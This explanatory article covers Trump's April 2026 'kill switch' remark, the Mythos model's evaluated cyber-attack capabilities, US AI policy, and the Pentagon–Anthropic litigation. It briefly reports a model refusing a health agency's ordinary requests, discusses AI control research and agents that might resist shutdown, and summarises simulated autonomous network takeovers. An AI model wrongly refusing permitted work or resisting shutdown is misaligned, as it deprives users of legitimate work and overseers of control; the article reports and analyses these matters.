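# Trump's April 2026 "kill switch" remark and his administration's AI policy

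## What Trump said, and what a kill switch is

In an interview that Fox Business broadcast on 15 April 2026, US President Donald Trump agreed with a suggestion that some artificial intelligence systems should have a "kill switch", meaning a way for people to stop them quickly. The remark drew attention because his administration had spent the fifteen months since his return to office removing federal rules on AI, arguing that they would slow American companies in their race with China. Later in 2026, the administration issued an order on testing AI models, members of Congress introduced bills to require shutdown mechanisms, and Trump came back to the subject. Whether the April remark was connected to these events is less clear than that week's headlines suggest. The answer depends largely on what the interviewer asked and on Trump's reply, which was brief.

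### The exchange

Maria Bartiromo, the host of *Mornings with Maria*, taped the interview on Tuesday 14 April, the day before it aired (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, Reuters). The full text is in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Most of the conversation was about Iran, oil prices, taxes and the Federal Reserve. AI first came up as a contest with China. Trump claimed that America was leading "because of me", saying he had let technology companies build their own power plants.

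Bartiromo later returned to AI with a question about banks. She cited reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called an emergency meeting with the major banks over a model from the AI company Anthropic. She said the worry was that "bad actors" could hack into banks faster than the banks could respond. Asked whether he saw a systemic threat, Trump said, "Not systemic, we'll work it out." He added that AI had some bad aspects but mostly good ones, including medical cures, and that "we have to be careful with it". Trump then turned to Powell, and he and Bartiromo talked at length about the cost of the Federal Reserve's building works, the criminal probe into Powell, and the chances that the Senate would confirm Kevin Warsh as the next chair.

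"Just to close the loop on AI," Bartiromo said at last, could the technology in a worst case undermine confidence in the banking system? "Yeah, probably," Trump answered, though it could also make the system "better and safer and more secure". Bartiromo then put two questions in one breath. She asked whether government should have some safeguards, and went straight on: "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?" (An AI agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running code or using accounts, and not only to answer questions.)

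Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He said America was ahead of China "by a lot" and was building plants that nobody had imagined before. He also said that AI would be bigger than the internet and that things always have difficulties at this stage. Bartiromo then asked about the midterm elections.

Trump's entire statement on kill switches was three words agreeing with a suggestion from Bartiromo, and he changed the subject within the same sentence. He did not say how a switch would work, who would control it, or what event would justify using it, and Bartiromo did not ask.

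It is unclear which question Trump was answering. Grammatically, "There should be" fits "Should there be a kill switch" better, since the natural reply to "should government have some safeguards" is "it should" or "yes". But people who are asked two questions at once often respond to the general point of both, and "there should be" could also refer to safeguards. The ambiguity matters because only the safeguards question mentions government. Trump may have agreed that government should have unspecified safeguards, or that a kill switch should exist, without specifying who should control it. The conclusion that he wants the government to be able to shut AI down combines the government from one question with the switch from the other. He may well have meant that, but the transcript does not establish it.

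Trump's two answers about the banks are also hard to reconcile. In finance, a systemic threat is one that can spread from a single institution to the whole system, typically through a general loss of confidence. Trump denied that there was such a threat, then, after a few minutes on Powell, granted that something very like it was probable. He does not seem to have had a settled position.

Trump had said more about AI to the same interviewer, Bartiromo, in February 2024, when he was out of office and running to return. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because there was "no real solution" to it. He seems to have raised the subject himself, while warning about a central bank digital currency. He had seen a video in which a convincing imitation of him endorsed a product, and he thought such fakes posed a tremendous problem for security.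 He said something had to be done fast. He was therefore alarmed about AI well before 2026, but his earlier concern was forged images and voices, which a kill switch for agents would do very little to stop.

### Mythos and the bank meeting

The model behind Bartiromo's questions was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, a week before the taping. It was a frontier model, a term that GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* explained as the most advanced general-purpose model at any moment. (Legislators and officials who use the term each draw the line in their own way, often by the computing power that went into training.)

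Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

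Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them repair their systems before other developers produced models with the same skills. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the programme.

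On the day of the April announcement, Bessent and Powell gathered bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the executives were already in town for an industry meeting. The details came from anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

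Regulators class every bank at that meeting as systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources also saw Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about systemic risk, and not a continuation of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Trump's "Not systemic" conflicted with how people close to the meeting explained it.

In April 2026, Anthropic was holding Mythos back by its own decision. No law required the company to wait, as GZERO Media pointed out. Hassett made the restriction sound like a bargain with the government when he told Fox News that Anthropic was "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic did mention continuing talks with US officials, but it tied any wider release to progress on its own safeguards, the filters that detect and block a model's most dangerous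 outputs.

The best independent evidence that month of how dangerous Mythos was came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

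The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Its testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulated company had no defenders on duty and no defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test is evidence that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody had let it in. Large banks spend heavily on defence, so the result is far from proving Bartiromo's worst case, though Reuters noted that banks also run a lot of old technology. Mythos had failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems that were part of it.

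A newer version of Mythos overcame that failure about a month later. In the institute's May tests, it completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### How three words became an endorsement

Fox Business' *Trump threatens to fire Powell, blasts Fed leadership as ‘incompetent’* led with the Federal Reserve, which had taken up far more of the conversation than AI. Reuters picked out the AI passage and merged Bartiromo's two questions. Chiacu and Heavey wrote that Trump had said "There should be" on whether government should have safeguards on AI, with "a 'kill switch'" set between dashes as if it explained what the safeguards were. The headline described him as backing government safeguards in the banking system. This is a reasonable compression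 of a muddled exchange, but it assigns the switch to the government, a point the transcript leaves open. The report also ended the quotation at "There should be", omitting the turn to China.

Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine working from the Reuters account, misreported the question Trump was answering. It said that Bartiromo had asked whether AI "could be trusted for the banking system", and that Trump had answered "Yeah, probably". She had asked whether AI could undermine confidence in the banks, so the magazine presented his acknowledgement of a risk as trust in AI. It also reported that Trump favoured giving governments the means to rein in AI or switch it off, which fully combines his separate remarks into one position.

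Campaigners had more reason to want a strong reading of Trump's answer. The day after the broadcast, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, published *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In it, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, said Trump was "exactly right" that advanced AI needs a robust off-switch. Aguirre then argued that software safeguards would not be enough and that the switch should be built into AI chips. Trump had not mentioned chips, superhuman AI, or losing control of it. The statement does quote the president's three words accurately and gives both of Bartiromo's subjects, safeguards and a kill switch. Aguirre attached his own programme to a friendly answer, which is ordinary advocacy, and sensible when a president has just left all the details blank.

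The Future of Life Institute's description of Trump's remark changed over the following weeks. Its monthly newsletter, *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*, said he had "publicly endorsed the idea" of a kill switch. By 5 May, Hardin (2026), writing on the institute's behalf in *White House working group on AI*, credited him with "some measure of support" for one. The second description is about the strongest the transcript supports.

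The political economist Ngaire Woods discussed the remark in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026). She presented Trump as an enthusiastic deregulator who had "conceded" the point when news of Mythos broke, but argued that the concession meant little because so simple a solution no longer existed, if it ever had. Skills like those of Mythos would spread to other models and users, and no single switch could stop them all. She wanted governments to set up expert groups that could share information quickly in a crisis, and to make developers meet independently audited safety standards before anyone could buy or use their models.

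### What the term covers

Very few of the things people call a "kill switch" resemble the red button the term suggests. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described a kill switch as a mechanism to shut down or disable an AI system that malfunctions or acts on its own in a dangerous or illegal way. Giella's two examples were an emergency shutdown under human control and a permission control that cuts the system off from the internet. The permission control stops an agent from doing harm without necessarily stopping the program.

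Businesses can already buy a kind of kill switch for their own AI agents. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes one called Agent Kill Switch, sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft division. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs to work. A bank that installs it can stop its own agents but not a criminal's, and the product gives the government no power over anyone's agents.

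A kill switch's reach depends largely on who has the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos through online services, so the company could in principle cut any of them off. If someone had stolen the weights, shutting down all of Anthropic's machines would not have stopped the thief's copy. Shutting down a developer's machines would also not stop other people's copies of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer lets anyone download.

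Bartiromo worried that criminals would use a model as a tool against banks, but she asked about a kill switch for "these AI agents", as though the agents themselves were the danger. A developer that controls every copy of a model can deal with both problems by turning it off, if somebody notices in time. Once other people have copies, the developer can no longer stop a criminal that way, and Woods's pessimism looks justified. His pessimism is harder to justify for a model like Mythos, which partners reached through online services run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

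Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has dismissed the idea for nearly the opposite reason. He argued in an NBC interview, quoted by Giella, that agents could not yet seize machines by themselves and resist being switched off, and that the debate only showed "how nontechnical various people are". He would prefer mandatory monitoring. His objection is fair if the concern is a machine that fights off its operators. But even if people can shut a system down, a law about kill switches would still have to specify who must do so, how fast, and on whose order.

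### Orders, statutes and promises

A president who wanted such a switch to exist could pursue it in several ways, some much stronger than others. One is an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, but it cannot give an agency powers that the Constitution or Congress has not granted, and the next president can cancel it. For example, Joe Biden issued an order requiring developers to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounted.

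A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It can create new powers and set penalties for violations, and it stays in force until Congress changes it, it expires or a court strikes it down. A bill has no legal force until it is enacted, even if its sponsors describe what it "requires".

In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily committed to giving the government early access to their models, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was to review. Companies may keep such commitments for years, out of prudence or for fear of something worse, but they face no legal penalty merely for breaking one.

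Trump's answer to Bartiromo had no legal force. He did not direct any agency to act or ask anything of Congress or any company. To shut down a private company's model against the company's will, the government would almost certainly need a statute, either a new one or an existing one applied in a new way.

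## The administration's AI policy before the remark

No such statute existed when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. The federal government did have a way to learn what the largest developers were building, but he cancelled it that day. Over the next fifteen months, his administration withdrew a major export rule, set out to overturn state AI laws and asked Congress not to create an AI regulator. This record is usually called deregulatory, and most of it was, but the same officials also called for research on keeping AI under control, and the Pentagon tried to make one American developer give up any say over how the military used its model.

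### Biden's order and its replacement

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. They had to report their plans, the steps they took to protect the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* summarised the rest of the order as covering general principles, federal agencies' studies of AI's risks, and protections for workers and consumers.

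The order did not let officials block a model's release or shut a model down. Someone who received an alarming test result could only have raised it with the company or with another part of government that had other powers. When Trump revoked the order, he removed a source of warning but did not change the government's power to stop a model, which was already close to nil. The warning would still have been useful, because nobody can order a shutdown in time without knowing what the model can do.

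Trump did this on his first day in office through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled a long list of Biden's measures. Many accounts wrongly credit Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* makes this mistake, as did Trump in an order of December 2025. He had named the correct order in an earlier letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

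The law firm Wiley observed in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the revocation left open what would happen to projects agencies had already begun under Biden. Trump addressed this in Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". If they could not finish immediately, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The word "safe" appears in Order 14179 only as part of the title of Biden's order.

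In April 2025, the budget office issued a revised memo on agencies' own use of AI. It kept more of the old approach than that order's tone suggested. Agencies still had to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, and stop using any that did not meet them.

### The export rule

The Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion" rule in its last week. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced AI chips with few limits. About 120 other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, faced caps on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely barred from obtaining them. The rule also extended export controls to model weights for the first time, covering the unpublished weights of the most capable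 models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. Supporters had wanted the caps partly because Chinese buyers were obtaining banned chips through third countries. The department instead responded to that concern with guidance warning companies about diverted shipments, Huawei's AI chips, and letting American chips train Chinese models.

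This loosened the rules for American sellers and their customers in friendly countries. The older controls on selling advanced chips to China did not depend on the diffusion rule and stayed in force. The law that authorizes those controls also remained. It lets the Commerce Department decide what technology may be exported, and the administration would use it against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The Action Plan and the testing centre

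In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The law firm Steptoe recounted both events in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* and noted that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the AI Action Plan that followed.

The White House published that plan, *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July with the words "Winning the Race" above its title. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at a Washington defence think tank, reproduces the plan's introduction, which compares the contest over AI with the space race. The plan was a non-binding policy statement, according to McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. Its main instruction to agencies was to remove regulations that might slow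 AI down. It also proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules.

But the plan had sections on subjects that people worried about dangerous AI had been pressing for years. These included interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its outputs, and control, the design of systems that stay within limits even if the model inside them behaves badly. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* lists a research programme on both, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was to run with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. CAISI was also to publish guidelines for evaluating AI systems, and Steptoe noted that the plan called for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks".

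A kill switch depends on work on interpretability and control. Operators need some sign that a model is misbehaving before they will stop it, and confidence that it cannot get round the switch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* put investment in interpretability and control at the heart of the plan. That overstates their place in a document mostly about building data centres, exporting American technology and removing rules. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, criticised the threat to states' funding, warning that it would deepen party divisions and might alienate Republicans who care about state autonomy.

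CAISI also continued testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under Trump. Both companies had agreed in August 2024 to let the centre, under its previous name, test their models before and after release. This testing continued well before the three other developers joined in May 2026. Early access to a model gives officials much of the information Biden's reporting duty was meant to provide, and probably better information, since they can run their own tests. But a company that disliked the results could still release the model.

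### The campaign against state laws

With little federal regulation left to remove, the administration turned to the states, several of which were passing AI laws. Republican leaders in Congress first tried to block these laws in mid-2025 by adding a ten-year ban on enforcing them to Trump's large budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. In it he argued that American companies were racing adversaries and needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He said that fifty sets of state rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business outside their borders. He also said that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing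 a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he suggested might even make models produce false results.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. He can tell federal agencies to make the law expensive to keep, and the December order set several of them to work:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
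- Every agency had to consider attaching similar conditions to its other grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to promise, in a binding agreement, not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when a state law requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs" would amount to forcing companies to deceive their customers, and so would give way to federal law.
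- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state versions.

The money was probably a more serious threat than the lawsuits. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, normally requires a federal law that conflicts with the state's, and Congress had passed very little on AI. The administration could argue without such a law that states were interfering with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court had made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

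The last item on the list, a federal standard for reporting and disclosure, is odd for a deregulatory order because it would be the same general type of rule as the one Trump had revoked in January. He wanted it mainly to displace other regulators' rules, and in this case he objected more to who was regulating than to regulation itself.

Trump also asked for a draft law, which led to the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released by the White House on 20 March 2026, less than four weeks before the Bartiromo interview. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it as a direct follow-up to the December order and the first of the administration's AI documents to go beyond strategy and explicitly call for legislation.

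Under the recommendations, Congress would not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and would leave regulation to existing regulators in each industry and to standards led by companies. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, on the grounds that it crosses state borders and affects national security. They also could not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

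Some of the recommendations were for Congress to impose new duties. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to add features against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and check users' ages by commercially reasonable means. One item on frontier models recommended that Congress ensure that national security agencies had enough technical skill to understand what such models can do, and that they made "plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with the developers. This was the closest the administration had come to a policy on the danger that Bartiromo would ask about, but it left open whether a plan could include stopping a model.

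The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the framework, described state AI laws as a fast-growing patchwork of confusing, contradictory and expensive rules in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), criticized the framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, written for university technology staff, judged that measures on child safety and training might move faster than preemption of state laws, and that Congress might pass nothing in an election year.

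The worry about start-ups is reasonable for a law like Colorado's, which covers ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans. It is much weaker for a law like California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, whose main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size can afford to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Trump's December order did not estimate how much state laws were slowing American developers in the race with China, so it is hard to judge whether the sacrifice he was asking of the states would help.

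The administration's approach to developers' safety practices can fairly be called deregulatory. It wanted to know about dangerous capabilities but was content to learn about them through voluntary agreements. The term does not describe its view of federal power well, because it was ready to use that power against states and, in Anthropic's case, against a company.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

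Most of the facts of this dispute are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work. Its terms were looser for military users than for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations.

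In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and kill without a human decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

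Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over his department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats rest on opposite premises, since a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and so essential to it that the government must compel its services.

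At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though those that depended on it, like the Pentagon, had six months. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, forbidding any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.

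The formal designations followed in early March, under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage those systems. Section 4713 of the public contracts code is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The distinction became important because challenges to the two designations went to different courts. Anthropic (2026) described both designations in its brief to the appeals court in Washington, where it contested the one under section 4713. Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation.

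Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to the company's conduct towards the press. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

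### What the courts decided

By the time of the Bartiromo interview, each side had won a preliminary ruling. On 26 March Lin blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the wider government ban remained blocked in California. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war. So in mid-April Anthropic could not win new defence contracts, but civilian agencies could use its models, and several were starting to try Mythos. On 17 April, two days after the broadcast, Amodei had a discussion with senior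 White House officials that he considered productive.

The case included a dispute over a literal kill switch. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that, at a hearing on 19 May, the Pentagon said it could not rely on a company that might shut off its technology at any time for ideological reasons. Anthropic answered that it could not control its models once the military had installed them on classified systems. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this did not settle the matter. He asked the lawyers to set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable. He added that it mattered little whether the problem was in the current version or in the one the Pentagon would need three months later.

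Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could simply decline to buy the product if it did not like it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 27 August Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the section 3252 designation broke the statute, which does not allow a secretary to bar contractors from unrelated business with a supplier. The government had stopped contesting whether Anthropic had a kill switch, so she was unequivocal that once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot "access,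 alter, or shut down" the model or see what the Pentagon types into it. A model in use does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before using it. The two red lines were only contract terms and had no technical means of enforcement.

Without the supposed back door, the government was left arguing that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this distrust could not justify the measures, since officials conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's black-box model.

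On 25 September the appeals court ruled the opposite way on the other statute, by two votes to one. The government had argued that the designations were separate actions and that Lin's ruling did not affect the one before the appeals court, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted what he called "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the court based its decision on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, which could make the model unreliable in war. The law firm Herbert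 Smith Freehills Kramer summarised the decision more broadly, saying the majority had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" to count as a supply-chain risk. Kevin Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different sort of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. As of November, the court had not decided on the request, and both rulings stood.

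### Who should hold the switch

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. Lin found that a developer cannot control a model after delivering it to someone else's secure computers. But the developer trained the model, and training largely determines what the model will refuse to do. If Claude refused an order during an operation, the refusal could have much the same effect as an unplanned shutdown. In a mild example from the court record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

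That example also shows the limits of the majority's worry. It involved a version built for the public, nobody at the health agency thought the refusals were malicious, and the Pentagon tests each military version for such behaviour before using it. Katsas argued more persuasively that a military that needs a new model every few months will keep depending on the developer's choices, however little control the developer has between releases. But the military would depend on any developer in this way, even under a contract without red lines.

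The dispute shows that the administration already had a firm view about one possible holder of a kill switch. Officials were content for Anthropic to control access to Mythos, but they treated the mere suspicion that it had such control over Claude Gov as grounds for blacklisting. Both positions can make sense, since a bank under attack wants somebody to cut off the attacker's model quickly, while an army wants nobody outside its chain of command to be able to cut off its own. But they cannot both follow from a general rule that developers should have a switch. A law requiring developers to build a remote shutdown into every copy of a model would create the feature that Michael accused Anthropic of having. Its drafters would have to exempt the military's copies or give the military control of the switch.

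### What the government could stop in April 2026

The ban on Anthropic showed how quickly the government can cut off its own use of an AI system. On the day of Trump's post, the federal personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude. Within days, the Securities and Exchange Commission had told its staff to remove the model from view, and Homeland Security was putting up firewall blocks. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude more heavily, gave its offices 180 days to stop using it. The agencies were acting as customers, and Claude kept running for everyone else. Anthropic announced a far more capable model less than six weeks later.

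The administration could put pressure on a private developer that did not want to stop, but it had very little legal power to force it to. It could exclude the company from defence work and frighten its other customers, and Anthropic put the lost business at billions of dollars. It could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth had wanted to use that law to make a company supply a model, not shut one down. Export controls were a possible route, though by April the administration had given no sign that it meant to use them on an American developer's own service.

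The March framework that the administration proposed to Congress would not have created a power to order an AI model shut down. It called for no new rulemaking body, and it would have barred states, the most likely source of a shutdown requirement, from regulating AI development. In 2024 California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Congress could still have given an existing agency the power to order a shutdown, so Trump's "There should be" did not strictly contradict his recommendations. Until Congress did so, an official who concluded that Mythos was too dangerous to run could do little more than ask Anthropic to turn it off.

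## The June 2026 order on testing AI models before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his first executive order on frontier AI since the "kill switch" interview seven weeks earlier. It set up a voluntary process for the government to examine developers' most capable models before release. Some lawyers and journalists called it a change in policy, but it gave no official the power to stop a model, and Trump had nearly declined to sign it.

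### From Mythos to the signing

Work on the policy had begun by late April. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met separately with technology and security companies and with trade groups about the dangers of models like Mythos. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests, limited to AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

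By the third week of May, officials had a draft order that gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The draft probably made this review voluntary, though accounts differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* said the draft proposed mandatory testing. But Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, an analysis from the law firm King & Spalding, cited Politico's reporting that the review was voluntary. The Associated Press also described the draft as a voluntary collaboration, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it "nearly identical" to the order Trump eventually signed.

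Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May. Technology leaders had already gathered at the White House when he called the event off, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, had urged him to reconsider. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. In April he had also gone straight from the kill switch to the lead over China. This time he was worried that an actual policy, apparently one that companies were free to ignore, might threaten that lead.

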